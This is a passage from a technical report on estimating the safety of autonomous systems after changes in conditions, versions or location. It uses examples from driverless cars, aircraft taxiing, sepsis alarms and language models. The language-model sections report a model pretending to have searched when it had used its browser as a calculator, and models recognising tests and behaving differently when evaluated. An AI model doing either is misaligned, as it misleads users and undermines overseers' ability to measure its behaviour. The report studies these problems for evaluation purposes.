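| 5 | 10% | 2.5 | 65 | 12.5% | 2.1 |
| **Overall** | | **2.29** | **500** | | **2.45** |

The estimated accident rate rises after 500 miles without an accident because the cars spent far more time than expected in condition 1, the most dangerous. With the old shares of driving time in each condition, the accident-free miles would have lowered the overall rate to 1.95. The new shares raise it from there by 26%. A model with a single accident rate would capture only the decrease.

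How much the mix should change is debatable. Popov's prior for the shares has the weight of only 100 miles, so 500 new miles easily outweigh it. The method also treats each mile as an independent draw from the conditions, although a car in heavy rain will probably still be in it a mile later. Popov suggests modelling a car's movement between conditions instead. If a developer deliberately sends test cars to difficult roads, those miles are good evidence about the accident rates but not about where passengers will want to go, so they belong in the second step and not the first.

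Because the steps are separate, each can use different data. In a companion paper, *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)*, Popov (2025) estimates each car's mix of conditions from its own driving but takes the accident rates from the whole fleet. One car in the example drove 7 of its 100 miles in condition 1, and another drove 45. By the same arithmetic as in the table, their expected rates are 1.9 and 2.6 accidents per 1,000 miles. The fleet average of 2.45 describes neither car well. Using only its own data, the second car would have an estimate of 3.0, because 45 accident-free miles provide much less evidence about condition 1 than the fleet's 127.

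Popov proposes that a developer could then restrict a recall to cars driven in conditions where the safety claim fails. The idea is untested on real vehicles. Popov searched accident databases from the US, the UK and Germany and found none detailed enough, so all the examples use invented numbers. If a car misidentified its operating condition, its miles and accidents would also be counted under the wrong one.

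### Popov's case against single-rate models

Popov concludes that safety assessors should probably avoid models that use a single accident rate, including conservative Bayesian inference. The next table shows confidence in three claims before and after the 500 accident-free miles.

| Claim (accidents per 1,000 miles) | Before driving | One rate, full prior | One rate, conservative inference | Rates by condition |
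|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1 | 2.8% | 5.4% | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| At most 2 | 41% | 56% | 41% | 36% |
| At most 3 | 82% | 91% | 82% | 76% |

The paper's figures for conservative inference in the last two rows, 54% and 93%, are too high. Conservative inference gives a worst case, so its result cannot exceed the 91% from a full prior. The paper wrongly applies the prior confidence in rates of at most 2 and 3 per 1,000 miles to a goal of 1 per 1,000. The table instead pairs each confidence with its own rate.

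The criticism still holds after the correction, because the model with separate rates gives the lowest confidence in every row. Conservative inference allows for the worst prior on a constant rate, but not for a change in the rate, such as one caused by a shift towards dangerous roads.

Defenders of a single rate can reasonably reply that each added condition leaves less data per condition and requires another prior. Suppose an aircraft completes 1,000 taxi operations without an excursion. A uniform prior on one overall rate gives an estimate of about 1 in 1,000. If the analyst instead divides the record equally among ten conditions and uses a uniform prior for each, the estimate for each condition is about 1 in 100, and so is the overall estimate. The record is the same in both calculations, so the tenfold increase comes entirely from using ten priors instead of one.

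Popov's model also assumes that the accident rates in different conditions are independent, so a failure in rain doesn't change the estimated accident rate in fog. But a single software fault can cause accidents in both. Popov accepts this, and points out that a single-rate model makes the opposite assumption, equivalent to treating every mile as if the car had driven it in all conditions at once. The true relationship between the rates is presumably somewhere in between. A hierarchical model, like the one for comparing tests with service, can let data from one condition influence the estimates for others, but someone then has to justify how much.

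A single failure rate is adequate if the mix of conditions is stable, which Popov thinks plausible for a large, established fleet. Otherwise it makes sense to split the record only by conditions whose failure rates differ substantially and whose shares could change. That probably includes whether the runway is wet or dry, but not the day of the week.

### CUBICS and the object detector

Herd and colleagues apply similar reasoning to one component at a time. Their method, CUBICS, divides the operational design domain into situations, such as rain at night with little wind. For each component, it keeps one set of beliefs about how often each situation occurs and another about how reliably the component works in it. Both sets use subjective logic, like Herd and Heinemann's method for the cone detector.

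The method was first tested on a simulated detector with known failure rates in eight situations. Over 5,000 cycles, the estimates converged on the true rates, though they remained less certain for rare situations. This shows only that the arithmetic works when the assumptions hold.

The more informative experiment used YOLOv12, an object detector, on 10,000 labelled driving images. Overall, it found 16,101 of 24,650 people, or 65%. The estimated detection rate was 58% on rainy nights and 25% in fog at dawn or dusk. The fog estimate rests on the 22 people mentioned earlier, and its central 95% interval runs from about 10% to 44%. An engineer who saw only the overall figure would not know that the detector had a problem in fog or that the tests had barely covered those conditions.

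When Herd and colleagues combined the situations into one overall figure, the average was still 65%, but its "uncertainty", as subjective logic defines the term, was 21 times as large, equivalent to a sample of about 1,150 people instead of 24,650. A conventional calculation would not produce such an increase if the mix of situations were unchanged, because errors in the separate situations partly cancel. The larger uncertainty is therefore more useful as a warning about thinly tested situations than as a margin of error on the overall figure.

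As one would hope, moving from a pessimistic to an optimistic prior raises the fog estimate from 22% to 28% but leaves the clear-daylight estimate at 65%. The data set contains only one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. The estimated detection rate for trucks on foggy nights is 33%, which comes almost entirely from the prior.

Herd and colleagues are frank about the limits:

- The number of situations multiplies quickly. Twelve yes-or-no conditions make 4,096 combinations, which would leave about six people in each.
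- The method never discounts old observations, so its estimates can become overconfident if performance drifts.
- They tested single components and have not yet combined several into a system.
- The overall figure includes only the situations that somebody thought to define.

### Stopped school buses

A system can have a good overall safety record and still fail seriously in one situation. Waymo's driverless taxis have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, yet some of them drove past stopped school buses with red lights flashing or stop arms out. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) follows the case through US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) filings. Waymo told the agency that it had finished installing a software fix by 17 November 2025, and filed a recall in December. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA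 opened a query into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents it had identified came after the fix.

These incidents hardly affect a crash rate, because Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, according to The Machine Record's entry on the query. More driving without a crash would have improved the overall crash figures even while the cars continued to pass stopped buses. The relevant measure is the share of stopped buses that the cars pass illegally, and calculating it requires also counting the buses they stopped for.

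Without that count, the timing of the incidents is weak evidence against the fix. If the fix halved the failure rate but the cars then met three times as many stopped buses, 60% of the incidents would still come after it. Waymo replied that it has had no citations since March, but this is similarly weak evidence for the fix, because the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and a citation requires a camera or a police officer to catch the car. NHTSA has not reached a finding.

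*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns about this kind of inference, which uses evidence collected for one purpose to support a stronger claim than it was designed for. Dividing the count by miles driven does not fully correct this, because the rate still depends on where and in what conditions the cars drove.

### Conditions and habits that the tests did not include

If a condition is missing from the tests, the analyst has no rate to reweight for it, but can estimate how often new conditions will turn up. A method that I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's bases this estimate on the conditions seen exactly once. If 8 of 1,000 taxi operations each had a combination of weather, light and runway that no other operation had, then roughly 0.8% of future operations will have a combination nobody has recorded. If the aircraft strays in at most a tenth of those,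 they add at most 0.0008 to the overall rate. The estimate assumes that operations are independent, and it covers only the features that the log records, so a shadow on the centreline does not count as a new condition if the log has no column for shadows.

Waymo recalled thousands of robotaxis after several drove past ramp-closure signs and into freeway construction zones, as CBS News reported in *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Waymo's published comparison with human drivers shows good results but excludes freeways, so it could not have revealed the problem.

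People also change their behaviour around a system once it is in service. Suppose a test pilot watches the centreline throughout every taxi and brakes whenever perception failover is slow. After a year without trouble, a line pilot may work through a checklist while taxiing instead. The failover works as often as before, but more of its failures become excursions. Reweighting by weather cannot correct for this, because the excursion rate has risen in every kind of weather.

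### A sepsis alarm in different hospitals

Hospitals have measured this kind of gap more thoroughly than most industries. In 2018 Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites earlier research in which, at its standard alert settings, the model detected 33% of sepsis cases among admitted patients, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

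A common measure of such a model's performance is the AUROC, the probability that a random patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient who doesn't. Assigning scores at random would give an AUROC of 0.5. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the first model's AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside evaluations. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* pooled three studies with more than 920,000 patients and found an AUROC of 0.65.

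One likely reason is that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the model's accuracy depended partly on how quickly each hospital's doctors acted, and could differ between two hospitals with identical patients.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022 and reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four other health systems. They set the alert threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

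| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases that the analysis excluded | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The developer's AUROC prediction held up well, and two sites did better than predicted. The second version also outperformed the first at every site. But hospitals need a score threshold to use the model, and the same threshold did not work equally well across sites. A threshold of 37 would catch 60% of cases at Emory and far fewer in Michigan. Every site had also tuned the model on its own past patients beforehand, so the results provide little evidence about how it would perform without tuning.

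The bottom row affects how the 60% figure can be used. Epic advises disregarding the model's scores during a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, and the study excluded patients who developed sepsis in that window. If those patients are counted as missed, the model caught about 42% of cases in Michigan and 54% at Emory. The result depends on how a demand is defined, and here that definition makes more difference than the gap between the developer's AUROC and the observed one.

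The share of correct alerts also depends on how common sepsis is among the patients. In the Michigan analysis, 4.1% of patients had sepsis. If the same model, with the same error rates, were used at a hospital where only 2% did, the share of flagged patients with sepsis would fall from 13% to about 7%.

### Simulated crashes and real ones

Simulation can supply conditions too rare or dangerous to test, but its errors then become part of the safety estimate. In 2021 Waymo published simulations that reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of human drivers. According to *Waymo autonomous vehicle simulation car crash deaths*, the software avoided all 20 crashes in which a driver had struck a pedestrian or cyclist, but none of the three in which another vehicle hit it from behind.

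Waymo's later road results broadly agree with the simulation for pedestrians and cyclists. Over 271 million miles, its cars had 16 injury crashes with them, 90% fewer than the 158 expected from the human benchmark. The simulation may overestimate the risk of rear-end crashes, since the insurers' institute found that other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind less often than they hit human-driven ones, although that result was not conclusive.

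The comparison is loose because the simulation covered fatal crashes, while the road figures cover any injury. Twenty successes out of twenty are also compatible with a true avoidance rate as low as 86%. A more basic limit is that the simulation replays crashes that human drivers had, so it cannot include crashes that only a driverless car would cause. Such results tend to overstate the total benefit even if every replay is accurate.

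The behaviour of other people is the hardest part to simulate. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) lists 47 contacts between Waymo's cars and other road users or objects, of which 18 happened and 29 were simulated. The simulations model what would have followed if a human safety driver had not taken over, but the paper acknowledges that they can only show what could have happened, not establish what would have. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) accordingly rejects basing readiness decisions on simulation alone or on real driving alone.

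### Forecasting how often a language model will misbehave

AI developers can check such forecasts more directly, because chatbots have enough conversations for developers to count even uncommon failures. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an older OpenAI model, deleted the last reply from each and had the new model write a replacement. Automated graders counted how often the new replies contained misbehavior, then applied the same rules to real traffic after release.

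The team tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4 and finalised its forecasts before looking at the release data. Across three releases, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. When a rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the forecasts got the direction right 84% of the time. In the categories where a comparison was possible, they were right about the direction 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual tests with deliberately difficult prompts.

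A much simpler forecast, which assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as its predecessor, did about as well overall. It was better in 9 of the 20 categories, and Williams and colleagues found no significant advantage for their own method. Their method helped mainly where behaviour changed, giving the better forecast in 8 of 11 such categories. Those categories matter most in a safety review, but nobody knows in advance which they will be.

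The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

Williams and colleagues found out why by running GPT-5.4 a second time, on conversations from its own release period. The total error then splits into two factors:

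$$\frac{\text{forecast}}{\text{actual rate}}=\frac{\text{simulated on old conversations}}{\text{simulated on new conversations}}\times\frac{\text{simulated on new conversations}}{\text{actual rate}}.$$

The first factor is the effect of a change in what users ask, the language-model equivalent of a wetter runway. The second is simulation error. With a perfect simulation, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold, so simulation error must account for at least a factor of eight in the calculator-hacking error. The team suspects the cause was a difference between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software that serves real users, and says it has since fixed this.

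Old conversations from other sources are still useful for forecasting, but less so. Forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, had an average error of 2.4-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for those based on recent OpenAI traffic. An outside auditor could therefore make a rough forecast without access to private data. Neither source shows how people will use a tool that does not exist yet.

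Simply counting failures in tests often misses very rare ones. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has a 90% chance of being absent from a simulation of one million. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a way to get more information from each test by measuring how close it came to failing. A model that refuses a dangerous request may still have a one-in-a-million chance of answering it, and researchers can often calculate this chance from the model's output probabilities.

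The method then estimates how the highest chance of a harmful answer grows with the number of requests. Let $p$ be the chance of a harmful answer to a given request. The method converts $p$ to a score, $-\ln(-\ln p)$, and fits a straight line to the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the fraction of requests that score at least as high. Suppose the most dangerous request in 100 has a $p$ of one in a million, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a $p$ of one in 10,000. Each tenfold increase in requests then cuts $-\ln p$ by a third, so the line predicts a $p$ of 0.2% for the most dangerous request in 10,000 and 1.7% for the most dangerous in 100,000.

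Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000, and their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk 86% of the time. When they forecast the single worst request, they underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the requests. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but counting failures in the test would often have given an estimate of zero. The forecast assumes that test and real requests come from the same distribution, so it does not correct for a different mix of users.

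### Systems that recognise a test

A language model may also respond differently in testing than in deployment because it detects the test. The measured failure rate would then be wrong even if the mix of requests and the simulation were accurate.

Williams and colleagues measured how recognisable OpenAI's tests are. They gave complete transcripts to GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of transcripts from every group of conventional tests and 5.4% of real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py.

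A model that can identify a test when asked does not necessarily act on that knowledge. During alignment tests, which look for deception and similar behaviour, the model's written reasoning contained explicit mentions of being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, depending on the test, compared with 0.018% in real use. The graders also judged more often in these tests than in simulated deployments that such thoughts had influenced the model's behaviour.

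To see what this does to an estimate, let $s$ be the share of tests that the model recognises, $a$ its failure rate when it does, and $b$ its failure rate otherwise. The tests measure

$$s\,a+(1-s)\,b,$$

whereas the rate in real use is close to $b$. If the model recognises 99% of 10,000 tests and never fails, only about 100 of the tests contain evidence about $b$. The 95% upper bound on $b$ is then about 3%, instead of the 0.03% that 10,000 clean tests would normally support. Running more tests of the same kind helps very slowly. This is the worst case, in which the results of recognised tests reveal nothing about real use, and a developer who wants a tighter bound needs evidence that recognition does not change the model's behaviour.

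The other option is to make tests harder to recognise. In the simulated deployments, which start from real conversations, all three of the team's measures of test recognition were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real traffic. Tasks that use software tools are harder to simulate because the simulator has to invent each tool's output. The team showed a model pairs of coding transcripts, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. At first it chose the simulated transcript only 11.6% of the time. After the simulator got access to the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services, this rose to 49.5%, about the 50% expected from guessing.

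## Reusing evidence after a software update or a move

After the developer retrains the network or the operator moves the aircraft to another airport, the fleet's own service record is evidence about a different version or place. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022) point out in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* that driverless cars change continuously but must be shown to have tiny accident rates, so repeating a long test campaign after every change seems impractical. In the runway case, a frequentist claim about overruns needs 82 years of clean operation, and the count would restart each time the network was retrained.

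Keeping the whole record after an update is also risky. Bombarda, Carminati and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates*, cite a Jeep update that made vehicles lose drive power and a Tesla update that often disabled Autopilot. Even a long record of safe driving before either update could not have revealed the fault it introduced.

### Proven in use, and no worse than before

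A "proven in use" argument supports a safety claim with a record of successful operation. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, accepts such a record only for an identical system under identical conditions, according to Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*. They consider it reasonable to call this requirement too strict. A small change rarely ruins a system's reliability, so the old record is still relevant, though less than before, and it is hard to determine how much less.

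Other rules require the new system to be no worse than the existing one. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) give two examples in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*. The US Food and Drug Administration simplifies approval for medical devices that are "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, and French law requires a railway to be at least as safe overall after a change as it was before. Neither rule specifies how confident an assessor must be in the comparison, or how much new testing that confidence can replace.

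A small doubt about whether the new system is as safe as the old one can dominate the result. Suppose the old system is known to fail once in 10,000 demands, and the assessor is 99% confident that the new one is no worse. Under Littlewood and colleagues' formula, the new system's expected failure probability could still be as high as about 1 in 100, because the assessor has set no limit on how bad the new system could be if that judgment is wrong.

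Littlewood and colleagues prove that using the old system's distribution as the new one's prior gives optimistic predictions after testing, even when the new system is certain to be no worse. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the old system fails on average once in 10,000 demands and a 10% chance that it fails once in 10. If the new system had the same distribution, 100 demands without failure would practically rule out the bad case and leave an expected failure probability of about 1 in 10,000. But suppose the developer's improvements would reduce the bad case to one failure in 100 demands. A system that bad would still have a 37% chance of passing all 100 demands, so it remains plausible, and the expected failure probability is about five times higher.

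### A model with two accident rates

Zhao and colleagues extend conservative Bayesian inference to a change of version or city. Let $X$ be the fatality rate per mile of version A and $Y$ that of version B. The assessor has confidence $\theta$ that A meets the engineering goal $\epsilon$, as in the single-system theorem, and confidence $\phi$ that B is no worse than A:

$$\Pr(X\le\epsilon)=\theta,\qquad \Pr(Y\le X)=\phi.$$

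Neither rate can be below the floor $p_l$. The claim is that B's rate is at most $p$. If $\theta$ and $\phi$ add up to more than 1, the worst prior puts all its probability on three possibilities:

| Possibility | Rate of A | Rate of B | Prior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both versions meet the goal | $\epsilon$ | $\epsilon$ | $\phi+\theta-1$ |
| Both versions just fail the claim | $p$ | $p$ | $1-\theta$ |
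| A is nearly perfect and B just fails the claim | $p_l$ | $p$ | $1-\phi$ |

After $n_A$ fatality-free miles with A and $n_B$ with B, the lowest justifiable confidence in the claim is the share of the posterior probability in the first row:

$$\frac{(\phi+\theta-1)(1-\epsilon)^{n_A+n_B}}{(\phi+\theta-1)(1-\epsilon)^{n_A+n_B}+(1-\theta)(1-p)^{n_A+n_B}+(1-\phi)(1-p_l)^{n_A}(1-p)^{n_B}}.$$

If the two confidences add up to 1 or less, the lowest justifiable confidence is zero.

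Zhao and colleagues reuse their earlier figures. They set a goal of being 100 times safer than human drivers, assume 90% confidence that version A meets it, and seek 95% confidence that the vehicle is as safe as human drivers. Version A has already driven the 69 million fatality-free miles needed to establish its own claim. If the assessor is certain that B is no worse than A, B needs no miles because A's miles count as its own. If the assessor is 99% confident that B is no worse, B needs about 19 million miles, and at 80% confidence it needs about 170 million (their formula gives 177 million).

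The last figure is well over twice what A needed, so an assessor might reasonably ask why the assessment of B should not start afresh. Zhao and colleagues answer that the figure of 69 million miles for A depended on a strong belief that A meets the goal. For B, the assessor has stated only the weaker belief that it is probably no worse than A.

### When a longer clean record makes the claim harder

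The formula also gives B's requirement for other amounts of driving with A:

| Fatality-free miles with A | Miles B needs at 99% confidence in "no worse" | At 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79 million | 194 million |
| 69 million | 19 million | 177 million |
| 360 million | None | 161 million |
| 1 billion | None | 167 million |
| 10 billion | None | 258 million |
| 100 billion | 867 million | 1.17 billion |

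At 80% confidence, A's record can replace at most about 33 million miles of B's driving, because most of the requirement comes from doubt about the comparison. At 99% confidence, B needs no driving if A has covered between about 93 million and 14 billion miles. Above about 14 billion miles, every 99 additional clean miles with A add about one mile to the driving B needs.

Zhao and colleagues call this stage "too good to be true". A car that exactly meets the goal has only a 34% chance of driving 10 billion miles without a fatality, while a nearly perfect car would almost certainly do so. In the worst prior, the record therefore makes the first possibility less likely and the third, where A is nearly perfect and B fails the claim, more likely.

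Salako and colleagues expect readers to object to a prior in which an excellent A implies an inadequate B. Experience rarely supports such a belief, but the assessor's stated beliefs do not rule it out. When the worst case is absurd, they recommend looking for evidence the assessor left out or a mistake in turning the evidence into beliefs.

### From winter to summer

A change of season leaves the car and the roads alone but alters how often each driving condition occurs. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a car that has driven in a city through the winter and will continue into the summer. They count exposure in scenarios, which are short sequences of traffic events. In their numerical example, the assessor holds three beliefs:

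- With 80% confidence, the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 winter scenarios.
- With 80% confidence, the same is true in summer.
- With 90% confidence, summer is no worse than winter.

The third belief rests on adverse scenarios making up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving. The claim is that the car fails in at most 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios. After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, the reported confidence in this claim is 0.844 with no winter record and about 0.899 with 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios. Further winter driving adds little confidence. The 1,000 winter scenarios are estimated to replace about 120 summer ones.

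They do not derive the 90% from the two percentages. Fewer adverse scenarios make summer safer only if the car handles each kind of scenario equally well in both seasons, but summer may have more cyclists or a different pattern of glare.

The results also need checking before anyone relies on them, because the paper omits its proof. For the same three beliefs, a formula from Salako and colleagues has confidence rising from about 0.83 to 0.85. Confidence peaks at 0.86 after about 2,200 winter scenarios and falls to 0.76 after 10,000. The exchange rate is also puzzling, because under the usual conservative formula, raising confidence from 0.844 to 0.899 with summer driving alone would take about 550 scenarios, not 120.

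### What a direct belief about the new setting changes

Unlike the seasonal example, which includes a belief about summer, Zhao and colleagues' model has no direct belief about B, so doubt about A and doubt about the comparison add up. Before any driving, 90% confidence in A and 80% confidence that B is no worse than A together support only 70% confidence in B. If the assessor also holds a direct belief, with 90% confidence, that B meets the goal, confidence in B starts at 90% regardless of the confidence in the comparison.

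This extra belief reduces the driving B needs. After 69 million miles with A, the formulas of Salako and colleagues lower B's requirement from 19 million miles to 11 million if the assessor has 99% confidence in the comparison, and from 177 million to 81 million at 80% confidence. But 81 million is more than the 69 million miles B would need if the assessor ignored A. A's record doesn't help B's case when the assessor is less confident in the comparison than in B itself.

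Confidence in B also dips slightly at the start, because the worst prior now includes the possibility that A is terrible and B is good. A's first clean mile eliminates that possibility, and with it some of the probability that B is good. Confidence in B can then rise as A's record grows, but it still falls in the end because the assessor has not excluded the possibility that A is nearly perfect and B is inadequate.

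Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues remove the eventual fall with a stronger assumption, unconditional improvement. It requires B to be no worse than A with probability $\phi$ *whatever A's true rate is*. As A's clean record grows without limit, the lowest confidence in B then approaches

$$\frac{\phi\,(1-\epsilon)^{n_B}}{\phi\,(1-\epsilon)^{n_B}+(1-\phi)(1-p)^{n_B}}.$$

This is the single-system formula with $\phi$ in place of $\theta$. Before B has driven, the formula equals $\phi$, so even an unlimited record with A cannot make the assessor more confident in B than in the comparison. In the winter example the limit would be 0.915, which suggests that the levelling-off at 0.899 depends on such an assumption.

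The assumption that an update is an unconditional improvement is easiest to defend when the update adds a safeguard. If an engineer adds an independent monitor that can stop the aircraft, the new system should fail only on demands where the old one also failed, though some doubt remains because additions occasionally do harm. The assumption is harder to defend for a retrained network, especially if the old network was already good, because retraining then has more room to make it worse.

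### Evidence that a change is no worse

**Regression tests** repeat old tests on the new version. Bombarda and colleagues simulated two driver-assistance functions, adaptive cruise control and lane keeping, in seven vehicles. The full set of 224 tests took 59 hours. Their method reruns the tests in which the old version came closest to violating a requirement. Across five updates, it found an average of 78.8% of the tests that the new version failed and saved up to about 3.3 hours. It works best when the new version has difficulty in mostly the same situations as the old one.

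Running a selected subset of tests helps find faults quickly, but passing it is weak evidence that the update is "no worse", because the selection method missed a fifth of the failing tests on average. Even passing all 224 tests would be limited evidence. If they were a random sample of the situations the old version handled, the update could still have broken 1.3% of those situations, by the rule of three.

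**Side-by-side replay** runs both versions on the same recorded inputs to find negative flips, which are cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared five pairs of successive language models. On one set of programming problems, each older version solved between 121 and 296, and its successor failed 17 to 40 of those. No single warning sign, such as low confidence in an answer, was the best predictor of flips across all tasks and updates. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) reports that a flip can occur even where the old model was confident, so replaying only borderline cases can miss some flips.

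Replay is possible only if the operator kept the inputs. Salako and Muhammad recommend storing them for every decision, along with the software version and operating conditions. They cite a US government trial of connected vehicles as a precedent. The trial recorded sensor data ten times a second with synchronised video, so that analysts could label the weather and lighting later. Like shadow mode, replay is also limited because the new version never steers the vehicle.

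**Comparing scenario frequencies** addresses a move rather than an update. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, divide operation into categories, such as heavy traffic on an urban road at night in bad weather. If $\pi_k$ is the share of category $k$ in the tests and $\theta_k$ its share in the place of use, the total variation distance between them is

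$$D=\frac12\sum_k|\pi_k-\theta_k|.$$

A distance of 0.05 means the two shares of any group of categories differ by at most 5 percentage points. The true shares in the place of use are uncertain, so the method uses a range of priors and gives an interval for the distance. The same calculation can compare two cities.

A small distance between the old and new operating conditions is reassuring about common conditions but not about rare ones. If a dangerous condition grows from 0.1% of operation to 1%, it may add only 0.009 to the distance while exposure to it rises tenfold. The distance also has no direction, so moving from an airport with 10% wet operations to one with 30% gives 0.2, as does the reverse move. Evidence that the system is no worse therefore has to include which conditions became more common and how the system performs in them.

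### Better on average, worse in the wet

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 images from separate taxi operations through an old network and a retrained one, then counts the images on which each network badly misjudges the aircraft's position.

| Runway | Images | Old network fails | Fixed by retraining | Newly broken | New network fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 9,000 | 60 | 50 | 10 | 20 |
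| Wet | 1,000 | 40 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| **Total** | **10,000** | **100** | **70** | **50** | **80** |

The new network makes 20% fewer errors overall but 50% more on a wet runway. This can happen because retraining adjusts the same parameters for every condition, and dry images dominate the average. If retraining were equally likely to fix or break an image, an overall split at least as favourable as 70 fixed to 50 broken would occur about 4% of the time. On the wet images, a split at least as unfavourable as 20 fixed to 40 broken would occur less than 1% of the time, so the evidence of harm on a wet runway is stronger than the evidence of overall improvement.

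Whether the new network is "no worse" therefore depends on the airport. After reweighting by condition, it makes fewer errors than the old one where less than about 18% of operations are wet, but 17% more at an airport where 30% are wet. If a developer justified the update with the average and then moved the fleet to such an airport, the separate arguments that the update and the move were "no worse" would both appear sound, but the error rate would be higher.

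### Deciding what carries over

An assessor can work through the following steps after any change of version, place or season.

1. **Trace the change through the bow-tie diagram.** *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) calls for an analysis of each update's effect on safety, followed by a revised safety case. The old data on obscured markings keep their weight, as they did when the operator relaxed failover. But retraining the perception network could change the situations in which emergency braking has to act, so the old braking record needs a second look.
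2. **Compare performance condition by condition.** Use replay and regression tests for an update, and scenario frequencies for a move. If performance in one condition has worsened, restart the count for that condition and do not claim "no worse" for any setting where it is common.
3. **Choose a method for each quantity.** For a barrier that fails often enough to count, discount the old data with a power prior. For accidents too rare to count, use the two-rate model. The versions described here assume a clean record both before and after the change, so they do not apply if the old version has had the accident in question.
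4. **State the confidence in "no worse" before calculating what it saves.** Salako and colleagues call it unethical and dangerous to choose whichever belief gives the most favourable result. The best basis is how often similar changes turned out to be harmful. To be 95% confident that at least 99% of such judgements are correct, an assessor would need 299 past changes without a mistake.
5. **Justify any stronger assumption separately.** A direct belief about the new version needs its own evidence, and so does unconditional improvement. Without the latter, check whether the old record is already long enough to count against the claim.
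6. **Calculate the new operation required with and without the old record.** If the old record makes the requirement larger, find out which possibility in the worst prior is responsible and whether any evidence excludes it.
7. **Keep the new record separate from the first operation onwards.** The assessor can then withdraw the old record if the two later disagree.

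## Deciding whether to expand, hold or stop

After settling which evidence still counts, an operator has to decide how much more operation to allow. This depends on the size of the fleet as well as the estimated accident rate, because a rate that is tolerable for five vehicles may not be for five thousand. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculate how much more a system can operate before the probability of an accident exceeds an agreed limit. They call this amount the confidence horizon, and it grows with accident-free operation.

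### Calculating the confidence horizon

The method needs one prior belief, the probability $P$ that the system has no dangerous design fault and so will never cause an accident through its design. If there is a fault, nobody knows how often it would cause accidents. Suppose the system has operated for some time without an accident, and the operator wants to allow $k$ times as much operation again. Let $x$ be the probability that a faulty system would have got through the past operation. It would get through both past and future with probability $x^{k+1}$, so the lowest justifiable confidence in an accident-free future is

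$$\min_{0\le x\le1}\;\frac{P+(1-P)\,x^{k+1}}{P+(1-P)\,x}.$$

With $P=0.92$ and $k=5$, the least favourable $x$ is about 0.69, and the confidence is 95%.

The table gives the prior confidence needed for other horizons, from Bishop and colleagues' results.

| Further operation, as a multiple of past operation | Prior needed for 90% confidence | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 52% | 72% | 93% |
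| 1 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 3 | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| 5 | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 10 | 86% | 93% | 99% |
| 100 | 89% | 95% | 99% |

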